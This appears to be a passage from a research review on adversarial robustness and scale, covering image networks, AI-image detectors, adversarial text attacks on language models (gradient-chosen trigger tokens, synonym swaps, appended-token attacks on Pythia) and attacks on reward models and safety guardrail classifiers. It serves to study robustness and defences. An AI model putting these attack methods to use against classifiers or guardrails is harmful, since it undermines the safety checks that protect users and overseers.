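Çağatan and colleagues' results don't support their claim that self-supervised models were "consistently" more robust on ImageNet. When the attacker could tailor the perturbation to each image, four self-supervised networks did better than the supervised one and three did worse. The supervised network ranks poorly overall largely because it did badly against universal perturbations, which apply the same pattern to every image.

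The averages also combine attacks of very different strength. One attack changes a single pixel and hardly affects any network, while another reduces all eight to 0% accuracy. Under PGD at 1/255, no network kept more than 1.2% accuracy, so the differences among these ResNets matter only for perturbations smaller than an ordinary image file can store.

### Do the differences carry over to linear probes?

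Çağatan and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the frozen features for other tasks, such as recognising aircraft, flowers and textures. Networks that lost more accuracy on ImageNet also tended to lose more on these tasks. The correlation between the two losses was 0.94, or 0.93 when comparing only the networks' ranks. Because there were only eight networks, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure is wide, from about 0.70 to 0.99. The correlations for separate perturbations alone were lower, at 0.88 and 0.79.

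So a network's vulnerability on ImageNet is, on average, a useful guide to its vulnerability under a linear probe, but individual datasets can differ. Under FGSM at 0.25/255, the supervised features lost the smallest share of accuracy on both CIFAR-10 (53%) and CIFAR-100 (67%), although they were in the middle of the group on ImageNet.

Part of the vulnerability may come from how the heads use the features. Çağatan and colleagues measured how much FGSM changed the direction of the features and of the head's output. Among the linear probes, networks whose outputs changed direction more relative to their features generally lost more accuracy. A formula based on this ratio and a similar ratio for the size of the change accounted for 56% to 85% of the variation, depending on the dataset. However, a formula with two predictors can fit eight networks well by chance.

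### Why the objective may not be the cause

The 2025 results are hard to reconcile with feature spread as a general explanation for robustness. MoCo v3, which pushes the features of different images apart, was among the most robust ResNets, but DINO, which doesn't, was among the least robust. Çağatan and colleagues also measured the distances between CIFAR-10 features, both within and between classes, and found no meaningful relationship with robustness. False negatives may well have caused some of the gap in Gupta and colleagues' controlled experiment, where little else varied, but other differences between training recipes seem to outweigh them on ImageNet.

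Training details can greatly affect robustness even within one family of objectives. Three versions of MoCo all use contrastive objectives, but under FGSM at 0.25/255, v1 kept 15.9% accuracy, v2 22.0% and v3 42.7%. MoCo v2 added stronger image alterations and extra layers on top of the feature extractor during pretraining. MoCo v3 added another set of layers, used larger batches and dropped the store of past images that earlier versions used for comparison. Çağatan and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the added layers, but they had no networks that differed only in those layers.

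Longer training doesn't explain MoCo v3's lead. After only 100 passes through the data, it kept 38.9% under FGSM, with clean accuracy of 68.9%, close to MoCo v2's 67.7%. Extending training to 1,000 passes reduced its average loss under separate perturbations only from 56% to 54%. For SwAV, going from 100 to 800 passes reduced the loss from 66% to 63%.

Data augmentation more plausibly explains some of the differences. Çağatan and colleagues compared three versions of BYOL. Under FGSM at 0.25/255, the decline ratio was 47% with the full set of augmentations, 55% with only cropping and colour changes, and 63% without colour distortion. The last figure is close to SimCLR's 65%, so changing the augmentation alone moved BYOL almost from one end of the ranking to the other. Averaged over all 18 attacks with separate perturbations, however, the decline rose only from 56% to 60%, and Çağatan and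 colleagues consider the effect limited.

The ranking of objectives also depends on the architecture. Under FGSM at 0.25/255, MoCo v3 scored 42.7% on ResNet-50 and DINO scored 24.7%. On vision transformers of similar size, DINO scored higher, with 51.4% to MoCo v3's 34.6%.

The attack can change which objective ranks first, even on one architecture. Gupta and colleagues tested three larger transformers (ViT-B/16). Under AutoAttack at 0.25/255, DINO kept 51.5%, the supervised network 47.0% and MoCo v3 27.9%. Under PGD at 1/255, the supervised network led with 27.5%, ahead of DINO with 14.1% and MoCo v3 with 2.4%. Unlike the ResNets, these transformers still differed clearly at 1/255, though AutoAttack might have reduced the gap.

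### Predicting pixels or predicting content

Masked pretraining methods differ in what the network predicts about the hidden parts of an image. MAE predicts raw pixel values, while BEiT and PeCo predict a code for each hidden patch from a fixed vocabulary learned by another network. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared these three methods with MoCo v3 and supervised training, using a ViT-B/16 for each. The three masked networks had 800 epochs of pretraining with a shared recipe, and all four pretrained networks then had 100 epochs of supervised fine-tuning on ImageNet.

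| Pretraining | Clean accuracy | PGD, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8% | 26.2% | 6.1% | 8.8% | 0.1% |
| MoCo v3 | 83.1% | 32.1% | 7.8% | 11.9% | 0.4% |
| BEiT | 83.2% | 25.0% | 4.5% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| PeCo | 84.5% | 31.2% | 3.9% | 13.1% | 0.1% |
| MAE | 83.6% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

MAE came last under PGD at both budgets and under AutoAttack at 0.5/255. PeCo beat the supervised network under PGD but fell behind it under AutoAttack at 0.5/255. At 1/255, AutoAttack reduced every network's accuracy to 0.4% or less, so MAE was no longer clearly worse than the others.

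Huang and colleagues think MAE is fragile because predicting exact pixels rewards attention to fine texture. When they blurred away the fine detail in test images, MAE lost more accuracy than the other networks did. Its output was also more sensitive to changes in medium and fine detail, where attacks make most of their changes. Fine texture is a plausible source of non-robust features, which are patterns that help with classification but that small perturbations can reverse. The blurring test shows that MAE relies on fine detail more than the other networks do, but it doesn't prove that this makes MAE fragile.

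They attribute MoCo v3's small lead to the stronger image augmentation used in contrastive pretraining, which masked pretraining doesn't need. If they are right, adding that augmentation to another objective might bring the same benefit.

MoCo v3 was more robust than the supervised ViT-B/16 in Huang and colleagues' study but much less robust than the one in Gupta and colleagues' study. Part of the reason is that the supervised networks differed in robustness. Their clean accuracy was similar (81.8% and 81.1%), but under PGD at 1/255 it fell to 8.8% in Huang and colleagues' study and 27.5% in Gupta and colleagues' study. The two studies probably also fitted MoCo v3 differently. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, while Gupta and colleagues' version, with 76.7% clean accuracy, apparently had a linear head on frozen features. Claims that an objective is more or less robust than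 supervised training therefore depend heavily on which supervised network is the baseline.

### Robustness curves for 55 models

In their 2023 benchmark of 55 ImageNet models, Liu and colleagues plotted robustness curves over a range of perturbation budgets instead of relying on a single one. Under AutoAttack, MoCo v3 made a ResNet-50 more robust than supervised training did. The 2025 study found a difference in the same direction, but with a weaker attack.

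The benchmark's main text describes MAE's effect on robustness as negative, especially at larger attack budgets, but its appendix describes the effect as positive. Both descriptions might be accurate, because MAE raised ViT-B's clean accuracy from 75.8% to 83.6%, so its accuracy starts well above the supervised model's and could fall below it as the budget grows. Huang and colleagues used a better supervised baseline, and their results support the negative description.

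In this benchmark, pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped ViT and ConvNeXt but hurt Swin. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows some design features from transformers. Liu and colleagues suggest that ViT benefits because its design builds in fewer assumptions about images, so more data can correct more of its mistakes. That doesn't explain why ConvNeXt improved, since convolution builds in strong assumptions.

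The training recipe could explain part of ViT's gain. ViT-B trained only on ImageNet had an unusually low clean accuracy of 75.8%, compared with 84.6% for the pretrained version. Swin-B's clean accuracy rose only from 83.4% to 85.1%. But ConvNeXt-B's rose by a similarly small amount, from 83.8% to 85.8%, so a poor starting point can't fully explain why pretraining helped some architectures and hurt Swin.

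### Frozen CLIP, Swin and DINOv2 features

*Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, 2026) compared more recent features in detectors of AI-generated images. Each detector had a frozen feature extractor from CLIP, Swin or DINOv2 and a small two-layer head that classified images as real or fake. An attack with full access to the detector (14 steps of PGD at 8/255) fooled the CLIP and Swin versions on every image they had classified correctly. The same attack fooled the DINOv2 version on only 62% of images.

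Musso and colleagues also designed an attack in which the attacker knows the feature extractor but not the head, so they train a substitute head and compute the perturbation against that. This worked almost as well as full access, with success rates of 100% for CLIP, 99% for Swin and 56% for DINOv2. Perturbations computed on CLIP or Swin fooled the DINOv2 detector only 8% to 10% of the time, but those transferred between CLIP and Swin succeeded about 56% of the time.

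They suggest that DINOv2's training, which compares both whole images and individual patches, produces features that depend on the structure of objects and change more smoothly. They didn't test this explanation, and the three networks differ in much more than their objectives. According to the counts in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), CLIP learned from nearly three times as many images as DINOv2. Careful selection of DINOv2's images could account for some of its advantage. Zimmerli's averages by training type also don't separate the effect of the objective from the effects of data and model size.

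DINOv2's apparent robustness may also come from a weak attack. In Belousov and colleagues' retrieval test, 50 steps of PGD at only 3/255 made DINOv2's features almost useless. That attack moved features away from those of the original image, which is different from moving them across a detector's boundary between real and fake. Still, it would be surprising if a detector built on these features really kept 38% of its correct answers at 8/255. Running AutoAttack on the same detectors, or PGD with more steps and several restarts, would show how many of those answers survive a stronger attack.

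## Do larger language models resist adversarial text better?

Language models allow a cleaner test of model size than image networks do, because one family of them comes in ten sizes all trained on the same data. But a small change is harder to define for text than for images. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but the smallest possible change to a text is to swap, add or delete a whole token.

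### What counts as a small change

Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers called an embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. PGD can't simply follow this gradient, because a slightly shifted embedding doesn't correspond to any real token. Wallace and colleagues used the gradient to rank possible replacements instead. Swapping a token with embedding $e$ for one with embedding $e'$ changes the loss by roughly

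$$(e' - e) \cdot \nabla_e L.$$

They calculated this estimate for every token in the vocabulary, then ran the model on the most promising tokens, because the estimate can be very inaccurate when the two embeddings are far apart.

Attacks are much harder when the attacker can only swap tokens than when they can adjust the model's internal activations directly. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023), controlling one token of a small model's output required changing about eight tokens, but only about 1/24 of one token's activations.

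Text also has no natural equivalent of the budget $\epsilon$. One approach is to allow only word swaps that keep the meaning. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which finds the words that matter most to a model's answer and replaces them with near-synonyms. The paper reported that the altered texts kept their meaning. But *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) combined people's judgements of individual swaps with a probability calculation and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks it analysed did not preserve meaning.

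Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, measured how much attack success rates are inflated by counting altered texts whose correct answer has changed. Their main task was MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-4 judged that three of five popular attacks changed the correct answer in about 40% of cases, though they estimate that its judgements are wrong 10% to 20% of the time. The TextFooler attack seemed to fool the largest GPT-2 model on 94.9% of examples. That fell to 6% when they counted only altered texts that kept the correct answer and got past a detector, though they had trained the detector on TextFooler's output.

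Invalid swaps could also distort comparisons between model sizes. If a swap turns a positive film review into a lukewarm one, a model that changes its answer in response is right, but the usual test counts the change as an error. A model that detects changes in meaning better could therefore look less robust.

Adding tokens avoids most of this problem. A spam email with ten odd words at the end is still spam, and the number of added tokens serves as the attacker's budget. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a budget of ten tokens allows about $10^{47}$ different endings.

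### Trigger phrases and AdvGLUE

Wallace and colleagues' triggers are added tokens of this kind, except that one phrase has to work on every input. They were among the few results on text available to the Stanford researchers in 2021. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of positive film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. On SNLI, a task much like MNLI, adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence cut three models' accuracy on true implications from about 90% to 0.5% or less. "Nobody" arguably changes the meaning, but "championship" also pushed accuracy below 1%.

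Two of these models shared a design but used different word features. One used GloVe, a fixed list of word vectors, and the other used ELMo, whose features come from a pretrained language model. The five best triggers for true implications lowered accuracy by an average of 89 points with GloVe and 90 with ELMo, even though the ELMo model hadn't been used to find them. The researchers trace the effect to biases in SNLI, where some words tend to go with particular answers. Much of the weakness therefore probably came from the fitting data, and better pretrained features didn't reduce it.

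Wang, Xu and colleagues published the first broad benchmark in *Adversarial GLUE* (November 2021). They applied 14 kinds of attack to five tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests. For the automatic attacks on words and sentence structure, they kept only examples that fooled three reference models (BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTas) and on which at least four of five people still agreed with the original answer. About 90% of the generated examples failed these checks. The final test set, AdvGLUE, has 4,978 examples. About half contain altered words, and the rest include rearranged sentences, irrelevant additions and difficult questions that people wrote.

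| Model | Pretraining task | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Large) | fill in hidden words, recognise consecutive sentences | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| ELECTRA (Large) | spot words that another model has replaced | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa (Large) | fill in hidden words | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| T5 (Large) | fill in hidden passages, plus labelled tasks | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| ALBERT (XXLarge) | fill in hidden words, put sentences in order | 91.9 | 59.2 |
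| DeBERTa (Large) | fill in hidden words | 92.7 | 60.9 |

Every model lost more than 30 points. ELECTRA had the best ordinary score but the second-worst adversarial one, so ordinary performance is a poor guide to adversarial performance. But the table has only one size from each family, and the families differ in design, data and objective. The filter also makes the test hardest for models that resemble BERT and RoBERTa, which may make the bottom three look more robust than they are.

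BERT and RoBERTa are the most informative pair to compare. Their networks are nearly identical, but RoBERTa trained for longer on about ten times as much text. It scored 16.5 points higher overall and led on all five kinds of word-level change, by 4 to 25 points. The filter is unlikely to explain the gap, because the examples it kept had to fool both models. The gap is some evidence that more pretraining helps, although RoBERTa's training also differed in other ways.

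### One family in ten sizes

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, isolated model size far better than the image studies, where bigger networks often came with a different training recipe or more data. They used Pythia, a family of ten language models all trained to predict the next token on the same 300 billion tokens of text. After the researchers replaced each output layer with a classification head, the models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, a 1,500-fold difference.

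They fine-tuned every model in the same way on 20,000 examples of each of six tasks:

- **Spam:** is an email spam?
- **IMDB:** is a film review positive or negative?
- **Helpful** and **Harmless:** which of two chatbot conversations is better in that respect?
- **PasswordMatch:** are two passwords the same?
- **WordLength:** which of two words is longer?

The main attack added ten tokens to the end of each text and used gradients to choose them. The success rate counts only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

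On IMDB, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on Spam, it succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million, and on WordLength, size made no difference. Clean accuracy doesn't explain this pattern, because it rose by about nine points between the smallest and largest models on both IMDB and WordLength, while robustness improved only on IMDB.

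Helpful and Harmless are less informative because even the largest model was right only about 61% of the time on Helpful and 69% on Harmless. Guessing would give 50%, so many of its correct answers were probably easy to overturn.

Some of the irregularity is due to chance. In an earlier paper, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) fitted classifiers to copies of the same model saved at slightly different points in the last 3% of pretraining. The classifiers' robustness varied widely. The choice of copy or random seed could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. The researchers suggest that training can reach many solutions that work equally well on ordinary text, only some of which resist attack. Each Pythia size also had just one pretraining run, so a dip at one size may be due to chance.

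*Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024) reported "little to no benefit from model scale in the absence of defenses". The researchers' 2025 paper, which has more tasks and a second model family, makes the weaker claim that larger models are not *consistently* more robust. The later claim better fits the IMDB result.

The second family was Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Size seemed to help on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and the effect on Helpful was unclear. Differences between sizes were generally smaller than in Pythia, partly because the range of sizes was narrower.

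### Adversarial training had a larger and steadier effect

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on attacked texts with the correct labels, adding 200 new texts in each round. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Increasing model size 1,500-fold brought a similar gain on IMDB, but the five rounds required only about 1,000 attacked texts, and their gain held against a much longer search (128 steps, compared with 10). With more rounds, the attack's success rate fell below 5% at every model size.

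Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each round required more. Larger models that started with an advantage kept it but didn't increase it.

The protection was fairly narrow. When the attacker inserted the tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When the tokens came at the start, no model was reliably robust. The effect of model size on transfer between attacks is also unsettled. In 2024, training against random tokens seemed to protect only the larger models from the gradient attack, but in the 2025 results, the smaller models gained more from this training.

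Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found similar limits in reward models, which score chatbot answers. They attacked the models by trying to make a rejected answer outscore the preferred one. Training against typos and shuffled words cut the success rate of those edits from 93.3% to 29.7%, but word swaps suggested by another language model still succeeded 95.0% of the time, down from 99.3%.

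### How attack and defence costs compare

Attackers can also spend more. Howe and colleagues found that the success rate $\rho$ rises smoothly with the attacker's computation $\kappa$, roughly as

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}.$$

The left side is the odds of success, so each doubling of computation multiplies the odds by $2^a$. Here $\kappa$ is the attack's computation as a share of the computation used in pretraining. This makes Pythia models of different sizes easy to compare, because the computation needed for both a search step and pretraining grows in proportion to the number of parameters. In most cases larger models had a smaller $a$, but there were exceptions, including Spam under a different attack.

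Attacking a larger model always takes more total compute, because the attacker has to run the model. That alone doesn't make it more robust. Attacks on larger Pythia models also needed more search steps to reach the same success rate, while attacks on Qwen2.5 models needed about the same number at every size. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also distinguishes between higher attack compute and robustness for chat models.

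Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time after a given amount of adversarial training. At every model size they studied, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation the attacker needed. But the defender only has to train the model once, while the attacker has to repeat the computation for every text. The balance also shifted towards the defender as models grew, and the researchers think defence could eventually take less computation than attack. That prediction extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested and assumes that attackers don't find a more efficient method.

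### Other tests of size

Other comparisons within model families are just as irregular. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) attacked fine-tuned classifiers with word substitutions. On a sentiment task, attack success rates fell steadily as OPT models grew. On three tasks, the rates were almost equal for Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters (13.5% and 13.0%, 15.3% and 15.7%, and 11.0% and 11.9%). In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), attack success rates fell with model size in BERT and RoBERTa but rose in GPT-2.

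Larger models sometimes resist adversarial text less well than smaller ones. In *Decomposed Trust* (2025), Llama 2 models with 13 billion parameters generally lost more accuracy on adversarial inputs than those with 7 billion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested classifiers that flag harmful prompts. LlamaGuard-3's overall accuracy was 59.9% with 1 billion parameters and 48.4% with 8 billion, and ShieldGemma's was 62.4% with 2 billion and 54.7% with 9 billion. The larger versions may be worse classifiers in general, though, because overall accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of attacks.

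*Bigger Is Safer* (2026), the main evidence in favour of size, compared 21 models that learn a task from labelled examples in the prompt. Models with more capacity, a measure that depends partly on the number of layers, tolerated a larger share of wrong labels. Parameter count alone predicted this tolerance poorly, and a model with 3 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 7 billion. Wrong labels are also a different threat from a small change to the text the model classifies.

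### Data size and objective remain largely untested

Every Pythia model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the experiment can't show whether more data helps. The smallest model therefore had about 21,000 training tokens per parameter and the largest about 25. Developers who increase data along with size might see a different trend.

The Qwen2.5 results can't separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of pretraining data. Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest model saw 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones 10.5 trillion. They suspect that robustness varied less with size partly because the dataset was huge and larger models wrote much of it. Saved copies of Pythia from early in pretraining could provide a more direct test, but the copies the researchers compared had all seen nearly the same amount of text.

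Pythia also has only one objective, next-token prediction, but models suitable for testing the effect of the objective now exist. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) pretrained models on equal amounts of text to predict either hidden words or the next word, and *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) describes other matched pairs with up to a billion parameters. Both papers compare the models on ordinary text. The nearest adversarial evidence is from *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, where average attack success rates were between 42% and 47% for both kinds of model, but those models also differed in their training data.

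## Does scale help more when training includes adversarial examples?

Most of the scaling results so far come from models trained without adversarial examples. Howe and colleagues did train text classifiers on attacked texts, and about 1,000 of these texts improved robustness on one task as much as a 1,500-fold increase in model size. This shows that adversarial training has a strong effect, but not whether adding data and parameters helps more when training includes adversarial examples. Most of the evidence on that question comes from image classifiers.

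### One training step and its cost

Adversarial training uses the min-max loss given earlier for adversarial pretraining, and trainers usually find the perturbations with PGD. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. One step of their training goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of 128 labelled images.
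2. Perturb each image with ten steps of PGD, each of size 2/255.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images and adjust the weights to reduce it, treating the perturbations as fixed.

Each training update changes the model's weights, so the next batch needs new perturbations. Gowal, Qin and colleagues warn that training with fewer than seven attack steps often produces a model with masked gradients. They found that using more than ten made no significant difference.

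Bartoldson and colleagues counted the cost in forward passes, where one pass means running the network once on an image. An ordinary training step costs about three passes, one to compute the output and two to compute gradients for the weights. An attack step needs gradients only for the pixels and costs about two, so ten of them cost 20. Adding the weight update gives 23 passes, nearly eight times the ordinary cost. Bartoldson and colleagues use a popular variant called TRADES, whose loss is

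$$L(f(x),\, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big),$$

where $D$ measures how much the attack changes the predicted probabilities and $\beta$ sets the weight of that term. TRADES brings the total to 27 passes, or nine times the ordinary cost. A developer with a fixed amount of computation can therefore afford only about a ninth as many training images for a network of the same size.

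### Why robust learning can need more data

The Stanford researchers' hopes for scale rested partly on a theorem from Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. The theorem concerns a simple problem with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input has $d$ values and equals $y\theta^*$ plus random noise, where $\theta^*$ is a fixed vector of length $\sqrt{d}$. A typical value has a signal of size about 1 and noise of size $\sigma$, of order $d^{1/4}$.

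A single labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The classifier sets $w = yx$ and labels a new input by the sign of its dot product with $w$. Over the input's $d$ values, the signal adds up to about $d$, while the noise mostly cancels.

But $w$ also contains the noise from that one example, and an attacker can use it. As in the linear example earlier, the attacker can shift the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, which here is about $\epsilon d \sigma$. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise in $w$ by $\sqrt{n}$. To keep the attacker's shift smaller than the useful part of the score, the classifier needs

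$$\frac{\epsilon d \sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \lesssim d, \quad \text{or} \quad n \gtrsim \epsilon^2\sigma^2 \approx \epsilon^2\sqrt{d}.$$

Schmidt and colleagues prove that about this many examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy when $\epsilon$ is at most 1/4. They also prove that with fewer examples, apart from a logarithmic factor, no learning method can do noticeably better than guessing. The number of examples needed grows with the square root of the dimension. That square root is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. These figures only illustrate the trend, because photographs are not Gaussian clusters.

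The gap can also disappear. In a second model, every input value is $+1$ or $-1$, much like the pixels in a black-and-white image of a digit. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value to $+1$ or $-1$ removes small perturbations, so it can learn from no more data than ordinary learning requires.

The averaging rule in the Gaussian problem does not model the attacker, but it becomes robust with enough data. The true direction $\theta^*$ is robust, so any method that estimates it well is robust too. If photographs had this property, a standard loss and a large enough dataset would be sufficient for robustness.

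*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports a relevant experiment, but first proves that the extra examples in the Gaussian problem don't need labels. A classifier trained on a few labelled examples guesses labels for the rest, and a second classifier learns from the guesses. Many guesses are wrong, but most are right, so the average still points along $\theta^*$. The method needs more examples than it would with true labels, but only by a constant factor. If half of the unlabelled examples are irrelevant to the task, it needs about four times as many in total.

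Carmon and colleagues selected 500,000 photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 came from, and labeled them with an ordinary classifier. Adversarial training with these photographs reached 62.5% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier method without them. Ordinary training on the same photographs reached 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy. The extra photographs therefore improved robustness at 8/255 only when the training was adversarial, though this result doesn't rule out a small benefit from ordinary training at smaller budgets.

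Real labels for the extra images helped only slightly more than guessed ones. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, adding 531,000 images raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from 75.3% to 86.0% with guessed labels and to 86.4% with real ones. Each extra image helped less as the dataset grew. On CIFAR-10, 100,000 extra photographs gave about half the gain of 500,000.

### Why a smooth fit needs a large network

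Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a result about the number of parameters. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant $\text{Lip}(f)$, the smallest number for which

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \text{Lip}(f)\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

holds for every pair of inputs. If it is small, a small perturbation can't change the output much.

Suppose a function with $p$ parameters fits $n$ training examples with $d$ input values each, and the labels contain random noise of variance $s^2$. If the function's mean squared error on the training data is below $s^2$ by some margin $\gamma$, it must have memorised part of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke show that, with high probability and ignoring logarithmic factors,

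$$\text{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\gamma}{s}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The theorem has three assumptions:

- The function changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters aren't astronomically large.
- The labels really do contain some noise.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that the outputs of any smooth function cluster tightly around their average. High-dimensional Gaussian clusters and spheres have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

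The proof is easiest to follow when each label is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. To fit these labels, a function must output $+1$ on many inputs and $-1$ on many others, but isoperimetry keeps almost all outputs of a smooth function close together. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ therefore fits all $n$ labels with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. With $p$ parameters, there are only about $e^p$ meaningfully different functions. The chance that any of them fits is at most about $e^{p - nd/L^2}$, which is tiny unless $L^2$ is at least about $nd/p$.

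A network with about $n$ parameters can memorise noisy labels for $n$ training examples. Under these assumptions, though, it can't be smooth, because its Lipschitz constant is at least of order $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. Keeping the Lipschitz constant from growing with $d$ takes about $nd$ parameters. Training a small network to imitate a large one doesn't get around this limit.

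A large network may still be as rough as a small one, because the theorem gives only a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, and a standard loss does not push the network towards that limit. Reaching the limit would not guarantee useful predictions either. Bubeck and Sellke show that the limit is attainable with a function that has a smooth bump at each training point and is zero farther away. This function fits every training label, but its output is zero, and so uninformative, for almost any new input.

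With $p$ fixed, the limit rises with more data, doubling when the number of examples quadruples. This result is about memorising noise, so it does not contradict Schmidt and colleagues' theorem, which is about learning the true pattern. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a developer can avoid the limit by stopping training before the network fits the noise.

Adversarial training has a problem with memorisation. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that classified all its CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack but only 47% of the test images. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) show that robust accuracy on test images fell late in training, an effect known as robust overfitting. The drop disappeared when they added 500,000 photographs to the training set. More data at a fixed network size helped here, probably because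 the network could no longer memorise its training set so easily.

The factor $d$ in the theorem depends on isoperimetry. Without that assumption, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a limit of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, which doesn't grow with the dimension. That limit would allow a network with about $n$ parameters to be smooth. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) adds that isoperimetry gives a tighter guarantee than a general-purpose inequality only for functions whose Lipschitz constant is below about $\sqrt{d}$. The theorem also measures perturbations by the $\ell_2$ norm, while most of the experiments limit the largest change to any one input value.

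Bubeck and Sellke speculatively estimated that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, assuming 14 million images and an effective dimension about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. The largest robustly trained networks at the time had at most about a billion parameters, so they may have been too small. But the estimate depends heavily on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke also cited an estimate of about 40 for that dimension, which would lower the requirement to some 560 million parameters, a size already in use in 2021.

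### Real and generated images on CIFAR-10

Hendrycks and colleagues gained 11.6 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by adversarially pretraining on about 26 times as many images as CIFAR-10's training set contains. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 24.3% to 33.5%, and clean accuracy hardly changed on either dataset. Removing the 153 ImageNet classes most related to CIFAR-10 lowered a smaller network's accuracy by only about one point, so the pretraining images didn't have to show the same kinds of object. Adversarially training just a new last layer on the pretrained features gave 46.6% robust accuracy, slightly more than adversarially training a whole network on CIFAR-10 alone.

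The gain may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Carmon and colleagues report that an attack with 1,000 restarts lowered the pretrained network's robust accuracy from 57.4% to 52.9% on a tenth of the test set, but the network without pretraining would presumably lose some accuracy under that attack too.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues isolated the effect of extra photographs more carefully by training the same network ten times with 500,000 of them and ten times without. Robust accuracy at 8/255 averaged 58.4% with the extra photographs and 50.8% without them, and varied by only about 0.2 points between runs.

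The photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which its owners later withdrew because it contained offensive images. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replaced the photographs with images from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They labelled the generated images with an ordinary classifier, then adversarially trained a new network on a mix of real and generated images. The table shows robust accuracy at 8/255 under a set of attacks at least as strong as AutoAttack.

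| Network | Parameters | No generated images | 1 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11M | 50.6% | not reported | 58.5% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 36M | 54.4% | 60.7% | 63.4% |
| Wide ResNet-70-16 | 267M | 57.1% | 63.6% | 66.1% |

The first million generated images added more than six points to each wide network, and the next hundredfold increase, with longer training, added less than three. The larger wide network scored about 2.8 points higher than the smaller one in every column, so the benefits of size and data seem roughly additive. A ResNet-18 trained with 100 million generated images beat a network 24 times its size trained without any.

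The generator learned from the same 50,000 images as the classifier, so it added no new photographs. Generated images probably help mainly by making memorisation harder. Even blurry random images, drawn from a Gaussian distribution fitted to each class, raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points. Rebuffi and colleagues got some of the benefit without a generator by pasting parts of training images onto one another and averaging the network's weights during training, which brought robust accuracy to 60.1%. Combining this kind of alteration with generated images brought it to 64.2%.

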